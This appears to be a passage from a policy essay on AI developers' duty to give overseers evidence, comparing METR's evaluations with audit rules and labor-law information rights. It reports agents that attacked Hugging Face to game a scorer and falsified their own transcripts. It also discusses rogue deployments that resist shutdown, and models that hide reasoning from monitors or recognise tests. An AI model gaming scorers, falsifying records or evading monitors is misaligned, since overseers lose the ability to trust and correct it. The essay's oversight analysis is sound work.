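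They used the message board to test this. They drew 100 messages at random and searched their roughly 285 transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more carefully and matched six. It then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

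Accountants check for missing entries in much the same way. They take a separate record, such as delivery notes, and look for each delivery in the company's books. A reviewer who starts from the books can find wrong entries but will rarely notice missing ones.

OpenAI shared its result on August 12 and offered a more complete set of transcripts. For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, it supplied 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. This time the selection rule was simple, and the investigators knew it. OpenAI included every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that referred to the main message board. When the investigators drew another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed they had identified who had written six more. They estimate that they ended up with just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

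After two visits, METR's evaluators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the fuller set of data, they could follow large joint projects from start to finish, and they discovered that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. If OpenAI had held them to the two days in the original plan, the public would probably not have learned of this from METR.

Most of the transcripts lack small pieces, and the agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board does not cover, although METR believes these carried only a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board. Comparing them would expose a careless selection, but a developer could in principle hide something by removing it from both. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary.

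### Falsified transcripts

A transcript is supposed to show every command an agent ran and what each one returned. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had made the record show something that had not happened. All the cases METR found were small tests that were obvious once someone looked. The agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool human investigators.

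The true share is probably somewhat higher. METR knows that its automated search missed some cases, and a more skillful forgery would be harder to spot. It found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting its earlier history. However, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems after July 13, which might have given them the means to do so, and METR could not investigate that period.

A developer may not know what is in its own files, but most rights to information assume that the company knows and might be tempted to hide it. Forlini reports that OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents had breached Hugging Face. A developer could hand over a complete set of logs in good faith, and some of them could still be false. A fine under the EU's AI Act requires intent or negligence, so the Commission might not be able to impose one, and a fine would not repair the evidence anyway.

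An overseer can partly protect itself by asking for a second record of the same events, preferably one that the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's logs, for example, belonged to a different company. The developer is responsible for keeping the records safe. According to METR's *Updates*, METR called on companies in October 2026 to treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

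### Was the investigation independent?

METR thinks the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions at a busy time and gave them more data than it had first agreed to. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that the investigators were conscious that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

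Critics replied that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the evidence and kept the power to redact. If it disliked the result, it could choose not to invite METR next time. Several critics also thought the team was far too small and saw no reason to exclude the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. One wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. If developers would not do so, the critic suggested that legislators consider requiring outside investigations of serious incidents.

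The critics are right about who held the power, but that doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. METR published unflattering details about OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts. It also corrected the many news reports that had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

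The influence is more likely to show in what METR left out or phrased gently, which readers have no way to measure. It comes mainly from METR's need to be invited back, not from money. METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could have bought its own API credits.

Readers may also take METR's work as an endorsement of more than it covered. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation and came out at the same time, but METR had not seen the report beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. METR did summarize the prompt, which told each agent to use only one intended method and warned that it would fail if it used another.

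### Four companies and the option of a silent exit

The Hugging Face investigation covered one company's accident. Earlier in the year, METR had examined four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

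Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, METR could run its own tests on the relevant models.

METR also had more freedom in publishing. The companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose and could ask it to redact or anonymize the rest, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

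METR reached its own conclusion because the companies weren't defending one for it to assess. It judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. It expected the situation to get substantially worse within months.

METR says the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing this. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

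The option to withdraw silently seems the most damaging of these concessions. A reader cannot tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and dropped out, or why. A company with bad results has the strongest reason to leave, so the companies that remain may look better than the industry as a whole. METR offered the option to get companies to take part, and perhaps it had to. An overseer with an enforceable right to the information would not need to offer it.

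### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also given METR a different job, checking arguments that Anthropic has already written. METR published three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover the risk that a Claude model might act on its own in ways that help bring about a catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger that AI might automate scientific research.

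| Review | What Anthropic showed | Limits on what METR saw or could publish | Did METR accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist | METR could not publish the checklist answers or verify estimates of computing power, and interviewed one employee | Yes, risk is low |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages stayed secret from the public, and Anthropic could veto the review | Yes, but METR was uncertain about one key claim |
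| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal review, some monitoring results, staff survey questions | METR saw only summaries of follow-up talks with staff, and Anthropic could veto the review | Yes, but only because of evidence from elsewhere |

The October 2025 review shows why a chance to ask follow-up questions can be more useful than another document. METR had given Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not directly rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its chain of thought. A model under such pressure may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

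Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, which a demand for existing documents might never have exposed. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had spoken to only one by the time it published. That interview was consistent with the company's answers but gives little support for a whole checklist. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

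By March 2026, METR was reviewing harder questions, such as Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain", partly because models may recognize an artificial test and behave differently. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

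METR judged that secrecy was justified for all five redacted passages, although it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside. Readers can see where those passages were, but the private correspondence is harder to follow. On several points, METR dropped or softened an objection because of something Anthropic had told it privately. In some cases it could not reveal what that was, so the public has to trust METR's judgment that the answer was good enough.

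In May, METR came close to rejecting Anthropic's case. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 first gave answers suggesting that it already could or might soon. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model had reached the threshold. METR learned from the correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also noticed that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance", so even that answer would not show that the risk was very low.

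METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate research. The private material revealed a weakness in the published argument, while the reassurance came from largely public information.

### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors have firm rules for when a client does not show them enough. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries use, an auditor who cannot obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" must issue a qualified opinion if the missing evidence could conceal an important error in one part of the accounts. A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for that part. If the possible errors are both important and widespread, the auditor must declare that it cannot give an opinion,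 which is called a disclaimer of opinion.

The standard also covers clients who restrict the auditor's access to evidence. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must inform the board and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible errors are widespread, the auditor should resign where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

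AI evaluators have no such rule, but METR sometimes acts as though it had one. In its May 2026 review, METR roughly followed the standard's approach, relying on evidence from other sources because the client's was inadequate. A financial auditor in that position could also give a clean opinion if the other evidence was strong enough. METR went further than an auditor normally would by telling readers how weak the client's own case had been.

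The Hugging Face investigation fits less naturally, because METR was not giving an opinion on OpenAI's account of events. It resembles what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the client and the accountant agree in advance what the accountant will check. The accountant reports the findings and offers no assurance about anything else. The work is useful, but professional standards do not let accountants present it as an audit. Similarly, METR's report is good evidence on its seven questions, but it does not provide any that OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own inquiry were sound.

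METR has borrowed the word "qualified" from auditing but uses it differently. It qualifies the statement at the top of a report to warn readers that a developer has redacted something important to the conclusions, as in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. A financial auditor's qualification concerns information the auditor could not see. METR describes gaps in what it could see itself in the body of its reports, in whatever terms it chooses.

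An auditor's qualification also puts pressure on the client. US securities regulators generally don't accept a listed company's accounts if its auditor has qualified or disclaimed an opinion for lack of evidence, so the company has a strong reason to produce the missing papers. Similarly, on a small scale, OpenAI offered further visits after METR's drafts warned that the data were incomplete. But OpenAI could have published the draft with its warnings, or ended the arrangement, without breaking any rule.

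Anthropic could have vetoed the reviews of March and May 2026. It did not, and it had allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. By contrast, the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. A listed company in the United States must tell investors within four business days when it parts with its auditor.

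## The duty to furnish information in labor law

If an American employer withholds a document, a union can ask a federal agency to order the employer to hand it over, whereas a financial auditor whose client withholds one can refuse to give a clean opinion. The agency and the courts derived the employer's duty to furnish information, which Congress never wrote into the statute, from a broader duty to bargain. Their reasoning might extend to people who oversee AI developers.

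### From a duty to bargain to a duty to inform

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it illegal for an employer to refuse to bargain with the union that represents its workers. In 1947 Congress placed unions under the same duty and defined bargaining to include an obligation to "confer in good faith" about wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The definition doesn't mention information, and it doesn't require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession.

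The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which applies the Act, filled the gap by reasoning from the employer's duty to bargain in good faith. It argued that a union cannot bargain sensibly, or check that the employer is keeping to a contract, without certain facts that the employer holds. The Board concluded that an employer that withholds those facts has failed to bargain in good faith, even if it attends every meeting.

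The second premise is easy to accept for wages. A union cannot calculate what a raise would cost unless it knows what its members earn and how many hours they work. By the mid-1950s, the Board and several appeals courts required employers to supply such figures. A company's finances were a harder case because a union can calculate the cost of a raise without knowing the company's profits.

The argument must also assume that good faith includes helping the other side do its job. An employer might sincerely want an agreement and still prefer to keep its accounts private. The leading case on whether it may do so is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956).

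### The Truitt case

The Truitt Manufacturing Company made structural steel in Greensboro, North Carolina. In August 1953, the Iron Workers union asked it for a raise of 10 cents an hour, and the company offered 2.5 cents. Dau-Schmidt's account of what followed, in *The Duty to Bargain in Good Faith*, draws partly on interviews with company lawyer Dick Douglas and a son of the company's president.

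Three years earlier, the Board had ruled against an employer that pleaded poverty and refused to prove it. Douglas knew the Board was looking for another such case, so he told the company's negotiators to let him do the talking. But the president, W. B. Truitt, grew tired of hearing the same demand and told the union, "If we give you that raise, we will go broke!" Douglas recalled that the union's negotiators looked at each other and smiled.

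The workers went on strike for five days, but the company did not change its position. In September, the union asked the company to let a certified public accountant examine its books. When the company refused, the union asked for full information about the company's finances so that members could decide whether to keep pressing for 10 cents. The company replied that the information was not pertinent and told the union, "You have no legal right to such."

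The Board unanimously found that the company had bargained in bad faith and ordered it to substantiate its claim. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the order. The court reasoned that a party bargains in good faith if it sincerely wants an agreement, and that it doesn't have to prove the claims it makes while bargaining. The judges also feared that unions would use requests for financial information as a "club", because some employers would rather pay an unjustified raise than reveal their accounts.

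The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Board, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that good-faith bargaining requires honest claims, and that if a claim is important enough to make in bargaining, "it is important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy." An employer that kept repeating that it could not pay, without making the slightest effort to support the claim, could therefore breach its duty.

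Black held that this company had to support its claims about its finances because it had relied on them to resist a raise. This is narrower than the Board's general argument, since he did not hold that unions need financial records in order to bargain.

The ruling had other limits. The Court held that whether an employer's claim of inability to pay entitles a union to evidence depends on the facts of each case. The Board asked only for "reasonable proof", in a form that would not delay the bargaining. The justices did not decide whether an employer must disclose information when doing so would damage its business, because the company had not raised that objection in time. The Board's lawyer had told them that proof of such harm would make it a different case.

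Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the minority, thought the Board might well have reached the right result, but for the wrong reason. Because good faith is a state of mind, he thought the Board should have considered everything the company did in the negotiations, including its offer of a smaller raise, rather than making "a rule of law out of one item" of evidence. He had a point, since the majority said that each case depends on its facts but upheld a decision that had depended on a single fact. According to Dau-Schmidt, most commentators concluded that the Court had in effect banned unsupported pleas of poverty, despite what it said about individual cases.

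### How employers learned to avoid the rule

The company had warned the Court that employers could easily evade such a rule by never claiming they could not pay. Douglas used this tactic himself in later negotiations, making sure his clients never made that claim.

*Labor Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a lumber industry dispute that the Board decided in 1957. A union had sent questionnaires to about 600 employers in the Pacific Northwest. The Board required the employers to supply the information about individual workers' jobs and wages, but let them withhold their production and sales totals because they had never claimed to be unable to pay.

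The Board and some courts later distinguished inability to pay from competitive disadvantage. An employer that says it cannot pay must show evidence, but one that says a raise would make it uncompetitive need not. The Truitt company had argued for the same distinction, and the Board had dismissed it as mere semantics. Lawniczak (1989), in *Substantiating "Competitive Disadvantage" Claims*, argued that employers should have to support both kinds of claim. In *Int'l Chemical Workers Union v. NLRB* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Truitt rule to a plastics company that the Board had cleared. But in practice, Dau-Schmidt writes, "inability to pay" has become something like a set of magic words. An employer that avoids them can usually withhold its financial records.

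### From a request to a court order

A union enforces the duty in several steps:

1. The union asks for the information. It must explain why it wants it if the employer asks.
2. The employer must answer promptly. USW's *Union Right to Information*, a guide for union stewards from the United Steelworkers, puts the limit for simple items such as attendance records at one or two weeks. Unreasonable delay breaks the law just as a refusal does.
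3. If the employer refuses or stalls, the union has six months to file a charge with a regional office of the NLRB.
4. The regional office investigates. If it finds merit in the charge and the parties do not settle, it issues a complaint, and the agency's own lawyers argue the case before an administrative law judge. The losing side can take the judge's decision to the Board in Washington.
5. If the employer ignores the Board's order, the Board has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. After that, continued refusal is contempt of court.

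The union cannot itself sue the employer for breach of this statutory duty and depends on the agency to enforce it. If the regional director dismisses the charge, the union can appeal only within the agency. NLRB's *Investigate Charges* explains that no court can review that decision. In Hohfeld's terms, the union has a claim-right, but a public official decides whether to enforce it.

The first decision on a charge normally takes 7 to 14 weeks but has recently taken much longer. For about eleven months from the end of January 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases, and it issued only 86 decisions in contested cases that fiscal year. When a new general counsel took office in January 2026, 18,221 cases were waiting in the regional offices, nearly 10,000 of them for more than six months.

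*The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the agency had decided 10,684 of the waiting cases by the end of October. Decisions can include dismissals, which rose by 49 percent in fiscal 2026, to 8,561. These figures cover every kind of charge.

New filing rules may explain part of the rise in dismissals. The rules, described in Venable's *Backlog Be Gone* (2026), require a union to submit a timeline, its documents and a list of witnesses within two weeks of filing a charge. If the union doesn't, the agency may dismiss the charge for lack of cooperation. Even when the union complies, the charge may have to wait until an investigator is free. Bureaucracy Times infers that the extra step led to more dismissals, but admits that the timing alone doesn't prove it.

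### What a late order is worth

The Supreme Court ruled in the Truitt case two years and eight months after the union's written request. By then the union had signed a contract for a raise of 2.5 cents at once and another 2.5 cents a year later, so it no longer needed to know whether the company could have afforded 10 cents. The company never opened its books, and the workers had no chance to check its president's statements. Half a century later, the president's son told Dau-Schmidt that the company had not been at risk of bankruptcy, but that his father's statements were largely correct.

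Even an employer that loses its case faces few consequences for the delay, because the NLRB cannot impose penalties. The Board usually orders the employer to supply the information and post a workplace notice about the violation. The agency can ask a court for a temporary injunction while a case is pending, but only if both the general counsel and the Board approve. By comparison, the European Commission can fine an AI developer merely for giving an incomplete answer to an information request.

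The duty is more effective when an employer wants to act without the union's agreement. An employer may normally put its last offer into effect if bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, but generally not while it is withholding information relevant to the issues in dispute. An employer that goes ahead anyway risks an order to reverse the changes and pay workers what they lost. In such cases, supplying the information promptly is usually much cheaper than fighting over it.

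Most employers also have to negotiate with the same union again in a few years. Archibald Cox, a leading labor scholar of the period, predicted in 1958 that employers used to negotiation would seldom object to giving the modest amount of financial information the law required. If he was right, the duty works better than litigated cases suggest.

### What unions owe employers

Unions must also furnish information. The leading example is the D.C. Circuit's Oakland Press case, *Local 13, Detroit Newspaper Printing and Graphic Communications Union v. NLRB* (1979). The *Oakland Press*, a daily newspaper in Pontiac, Michigan, relied on the printers' union to send extra press workers when it needed them. The union kept sending regular employees at overtime rates. The company wanted a new contract that would guarantee workers at ordinary rates. In October 1976 it asked how many such workers the union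 had available, and the union refused to say.

The union relied on *Truitt*, arguing that it had nothing to prove because it had never claimed to be unable to supply workers at ordinary rates. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that supporting one's own claims was only one reason to disclose information. Here the company needed the figures to decide whether to stand firm and risk a strike, change its proposal or drop it. The union's insistence that it would never give way made no difference, because parties often say that and later compromise. The ruling came in 1979, more than two years after the request.

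Dau-Schmidt uses a simple game to show why the law might encourage employers and unions to share information. In the game, an employer and a union have $10 to divide. If both cooperate, each gets $5. If only one cooperates, it gets $2 and the other gets $8. If both refuse, a strike wastes $4 and each gets $3.

Each side does better by being stubborn whatever the other does, because it gets $8 instead of $5 if the other cooperates and $3 instead of $2 if the other is stubborn. If both reason this way, each gets $3 when they could have had $5. In experiments with such games, people cooperated more often when they had enough information to tell whether the other side was treating them fairly, and when they expected to deal with each other again. The duty to furnish information provides the first condition.

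### European rights to information and experts

Germany and the European Union have written workers' information rights into legislation, so nobody has to derive them from a duty to bargain. Both also recognize that workers may need help understanding the information they receive.

The German Works Constitution Act gives these rights to works councils, which are separate from unions and are elected by employees to represent them inside a company. An employer must give the council all the information it needs for its tasks, in good time. The council can also call in an outside expert at the employer's expense if it needs one. The council and the employer must agree on the expert, the scope of the work and its cost, but if the employer refuses, the council can go to a labor court.

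Since a reform in June 2021, employers can no longer delay the process by disputing whether the council needs an expert on AI. The Act now treats an expert as necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job. The employer and the council still have to agree on the person and the fee. The reform also made clear that an employer planning new working procedures must tell the council if they involve AI.

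The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organize work through an app, such as food delivery services. These companies must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor the workers or make decisions about them, what kinds of data the systems use, and which factors weigh most heavily in the decisions. Representatives are entitled to detailed information before a system comes into use, and again whenever they ask.

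The representatives may also choose an expert to help them. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. Such a platform pays for an expert it did not choose, whereas under the White House Accord the developer both chooses and pays the expert.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, workers generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself.

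Both laws concern AI that a company uses to manage its own workers. A German works council can ask how its employer's hiring software ranks candidates, but an employer that bought the software may know little more than the supplier has told it. The council has no right to demand test results from the company that trained the underlying model.

### Does the comparison with AI oversight hold?

*Truitt* binds employers and unions, and these European laws protect workers. None of them gives AI evaluators any rights, so applying their reasoning to AI oversight is an argument by analogy.

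A developer's claim about safety closely resembles the claim in *Truitt*. W. B. Truitt said the raise would ruin the company to get the union to accept less, much as a developer says a model's risk is low to get regulators and customers to accept the model. In both cases the party making the claim holds the evidence and gains if others believe the claim. Under a rule like the one in *Truitt*, an overseer could demand records such as the correspondence behind Anthropic's staff survey, and the developer could not simply repeat its conclusion.

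Developers could avoid such a rule as employers do, by claiming less. Anthropic would have to give an overseer evidence about how much AI speeds up its research, but a rival that had published nothing on the subject would not. Lawyers would soon advise developers to make their safety reports vaguer.

Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to make the claims in the first place. California's SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but it would also need to require developers to support each summary on request.

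The reasoning in the Oakland Press case avoids the problem because it depends on what the recipient has to do, not on what the other side has claimed. If a legislature gives an overseer a job, it should presumably also give it the means to do that job. The European Commission doesn't need this inference because Article 91 of the AI Act explicitly gives it the power to demand information. The inference would be more useful to a body such as the New York office that will supervise developers from 2027, if its statute set it a task without listing every record the task required.

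An evaluator working under contract can use this argument to demand only the information it needs for the work the contract covers, so a developer can limit its duty to furnish information by agreeing to a narrower investigation. OpenAI agreed that METR would investigate how OpenAI's agents had collaborated in the Hugging Face attack. One could reasonably read that agreement as requiring OpenAI to provide a fair sample of the agents' messages, even if this wasn't written down. But the same reasoning gives METR no claim to records about OpenAI's safeguards, which the agreement excluded.

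A more serious objection is that evaluators lack a union's legal standing and independence. The 1935 Act forbids employers to dominate or finance a union, because many companies had set up company unions that they controlled. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays looks like a company union. A stronger right to information may achieve little if the auditor does not want to use it, so legislators would need to decide who appoints the auditor as well as what the auditor can see.

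Unions can also strike, whereas an evaluator can only stop work and say why, if its contract allows that. But a right to information can work without a right to strike. The strike at Truitt won the workers neither their raise nor a look at the books. German law forbids works councils to call strikes, yet gives them stronger rights to information than American unions have. The councils can manage without strikes because the employer cannot replace them and a court can enforce their rights, but most AI evaluators have neither protection.

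In Dau-Schmidt's game, the prospect of meeting again encourages an employer and a union to treat each other fairly because neither can easily end the relationship. A developer can stop working with an evaluator, so the evaluator has more reason to worry about the relationship than the developer does.

Leaks can also do wider harm in AI oversight than in labor relations. If a union leaks a company's accounts, the company may lose customers or bargaining power. An evaluator who leaks the weights of an advanced model lets anyone who obtains them make copies, and the people harmed may have no connection with the developer. *Truitt* offers no guidance on this risk, because the company had not properly argued that disclosure would hurt it. Still, much of what overseers request, such as answers to an employee survey, is far less dangerous than weights.

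An overseer also represents people who don't take part in the negotiations. A union may give up a request for information in exchange for a better raise, and its members can vote its leaders out if they dislike the bargain. METR also made a bargain when it let companies withdraw silently from its Frontier Risk Report, but the public had no say in it and was worse off as a result.

The Supreme Court said in a 1960 case that collective bargaining "cannot be equated with an academic collective search for truth". Under labor law, a negotiation can count as a success if both sides accept the result, even if one of them bluffed. A safety review that satisfies both the developer and the evaluator has still failed if its conclusion is wrong. This difference probably strengthens the case for disclosure, because an overseer that must find the truth needs better evidence than a union that only has to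 reach a deal. But it also means an overseer should have less freedom than a union to trade away its rights.

Overseers should owe AI developers only part of the duty to inform that unions owe employers. A developer should be able to see the evidence for an unfavorable finding in time to correct mistakes, much as the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer should not be able to demand the evaluator's tests in advance, because it could then prepare the model for them.

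Labor law's slow remedies would work less well in AI oversight than in wage disputes. In the time between the union's request and the final ruling in *Truitt*, a developer today would release several generations of models, and evidence about the first would be of little use in judging the last. The rule on bargaining deadlocks suggests a better remedy: an employer that withholds relevant information generally cannot impose its own terms, so it has a reason to answer quickly. A regulator could refuse to let a developer rely on a safety claim, for instance to justify releasing a model, until the developer has produced the evidence for it.

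## Which information counts as relevant

If a developer has to produce evidence for a safety claim, someone must decide which of its records count as evidence. Labor boards, courts and regulators do this by judging relevance, the connection between the information and the task it is requested for. A payroll is relevant to a dispute about wages but not to an inquiry into whether a machine is safe. Anyone judging a request therefore has to know what the requester is trying to do and how close a connection the law requires.

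### The machines that left the factory

The U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967) is the leading American case on how close the connection must be. Acme's contract with its union said the company would generally not subcontract its workers' jobs if this would cause layoffs. Under the contract, if Acme moved equipment to another of its plants, workers who lost their jobs or dropped a grade as a result could transfer there and keep their seniority.

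In January 1964, the union discovered that machinery was leaving the plant. When it asked about this, Acme's foremen replied that the company had not broken the contract and so did not have to answer questions. The union filed 11 grievances and wrote to ask how many machines had left, when and why each had left, where it had gone, and whether it was now being used for production elsewhere.

Acme refused. The contract allowed five days for filing a grievance, and the company said it had not laid off or downgraded anyone in the five days before the request. An appeals court sided with Acme because it thought the NLRB should leave disputes about the contract's meaning to an arbitrator, as the contract provided.

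The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Board had acted only "upon the probability that the desired information was relevant" and would help the union do its job. He called this a "discovery-type standard", after discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side must give the other information that might bear on the case, even if it later turns out not to matter.

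The Board had not decided whether Acme broke the contract. The answers might show that no work had moved, or the arbitrator might accept Acme's argument about the five days. But without the answers, the union might have to pay for an arbitration and then learn that the machines were on "the junk heap". Stewart expected disclosure to get rid of weak complaints early, which would also benefit an AI developer whose test results were good.

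### What a union has to show

The Board presumes that information about the workers a union represents, such as their pay, benefits, names and addresses, is relevant to the union's work, so the union doesn't have to show that it is. The employer can try to rebut the presumption. The union has to show the relevance of any other information it wants, including information about other employees or the company's customers.

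In the 1978 *Westinghouse* case, the Board considered both kinds of information. The union represented workers at forty Westinghouse plants under contracts that banned discrimination. It asked for statistics on jobs, pay, hiring and promotion by race and sex; copies of discrimination complaints against the company; and the affirmative action plan that the company, as a federal contractor, had to write to ensure equal opportunity.

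According to the *Forty-Fourth Annual Report of the National Labor Relations Board*, the Board presumed that statistics about the union's own members were relevant. It did not presume that the complaints were relevant, but the union had shown that it needed them to see where employees were unhappy and to check that any settlements were consistent with the contract. The union wanted the plan because it feared the plan might contain promises that conflicted with the contract, but the Board considered this fear speculative and rejected the request.

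Westinghouse and General Motors, which had lost a similar case, challenged the Board's orders. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the Board about the statistics and the plans but not about the complaints (*International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machineworkers v. National Labor Relations Board*, 1981). The judges thought that colleagues could often recognize who had written a complaint even without a name on it. The union therefore received only a summary of the number of complaints and their types, dates and alleged grounds. A requester may thus have a good claim to the information in a document but not to the document itself.

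It is less clear what a union must show to get other information. Proskauer's *Union's Failure to Provide Factual Reasons as to Why It Needed Certain Information* (2020) describes a request that failed. G4S, a security company, had taken over guarding a waste treatment plant, and the guards' union asked for the company's contract with the plant. The union wrote that "the entirety of our work is based off this contract" and offered to sign a nondisclosure agreement. It also sent a government memorandum describing the previous security company's contract.

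The Board ruled that the union needed a reasonable belief, supported by objective evidence, that the contract was relevant. The union had only assumed that the contract affected the guards' working conditions, and the new contract might differ from the old one. The ruling seems harsh, since a contract to guard a plant very probably covers what the guards do. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, thinks the case would have gone the other way three years earlier, when the Board had different members.

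A union in northwest Montana did better in January 2026. Its contract with the telephone company CenturyTel restricted the use of outside workers, and it sent the company 18 questions about non-union "National Technicians". A manager told the union by phone that these technicians had been in its area "a few times but not very many". The company's human resources adviser then wrote that the technicians were not doing the union's work and asked why the information was relevant. The union replied that it had a right to make "an independent determination".

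Judge Rogers (2026), in *CenturyTel of Montana, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, upheld the Board's order to answer. Quoting an earlier case, she wrote that "the threshold for relevance is low" and that a union need not point to a particular dispute. This union had the manager's admission, reports of the same practice in Missouri and Texas, and two grievances about similar conduct that it had settled in 2018. The union in G4S had only a suspicion.

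In the NLRB's *CenturyTel of Montana, Inc* (2024), the company learned only at the hearing about the reports from other states and the union's reliance on the old grievances. The Board's precedents allow this, as long as the union had a reasonable belief when it made the request. One Board member dissented, arguing that unions should give employers the supporting facts along with the request, as a different appeals court requires. That rule would make requests easier for employers to judge. But under a similar rule, an AI overseer whose facts came from a whistleblower might have to choose between exposing the source and dropping the request.

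### What a regulator has to show

A US agency with legal authority to investigate has an easier task. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and a court backed the order. The companies reported that they were complying. About four years later, the FTC demanded new, much more detailed reports, including prices and terms of sale. Morton Salt and International Salt refused. They pointed out that the FTC had not accused them of any violation and called the demand a "fishing expedition".

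In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers argued that the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information was a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, assumed that it was and still ruled against them. He compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate on a mere suspicion that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not". Even if an agency is motivated by nothing more than "official curiosity", its demand is lawful if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant".

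The European Commission may request additional information from an AI developer that is necessary for assessing compliance with the AI Act. As worded, this is the strictest of the tests, since many relevant records aren't necessary for that purpose. But the Act doesn't define "necessary". In competition cases, where the Commission has a similar power, EU courts have accepted requests if the Commission could reasonably suppose the information would help it decide whether a company had broken the law. The courts also expect the Commission to explain its requests properly, and in 2016 the Court of Justice annulled requests to several cement makers because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely.

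If judges read the AI Act the same way, the Commission's task will be only slightly harder than an American agency's. The *Morton Salt* test is still the easiest to meet, except when a union asks about its own members, in which case it doesn't have to show anything. The agency's advantage makes sense because Congress had already given the FTC the job of monitoring the salt companies, whereas a union that asks about people it doesn't represent has to explain why the information is relevant to it. Independent AI evaluators cannot use the *Morton Salt* test because no legislature has given them authority to investigate.

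### Seven requests about a biological weapon

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and an overseer asks for seven kinds of record to check this. The table applies each test to the overseer it suits best:

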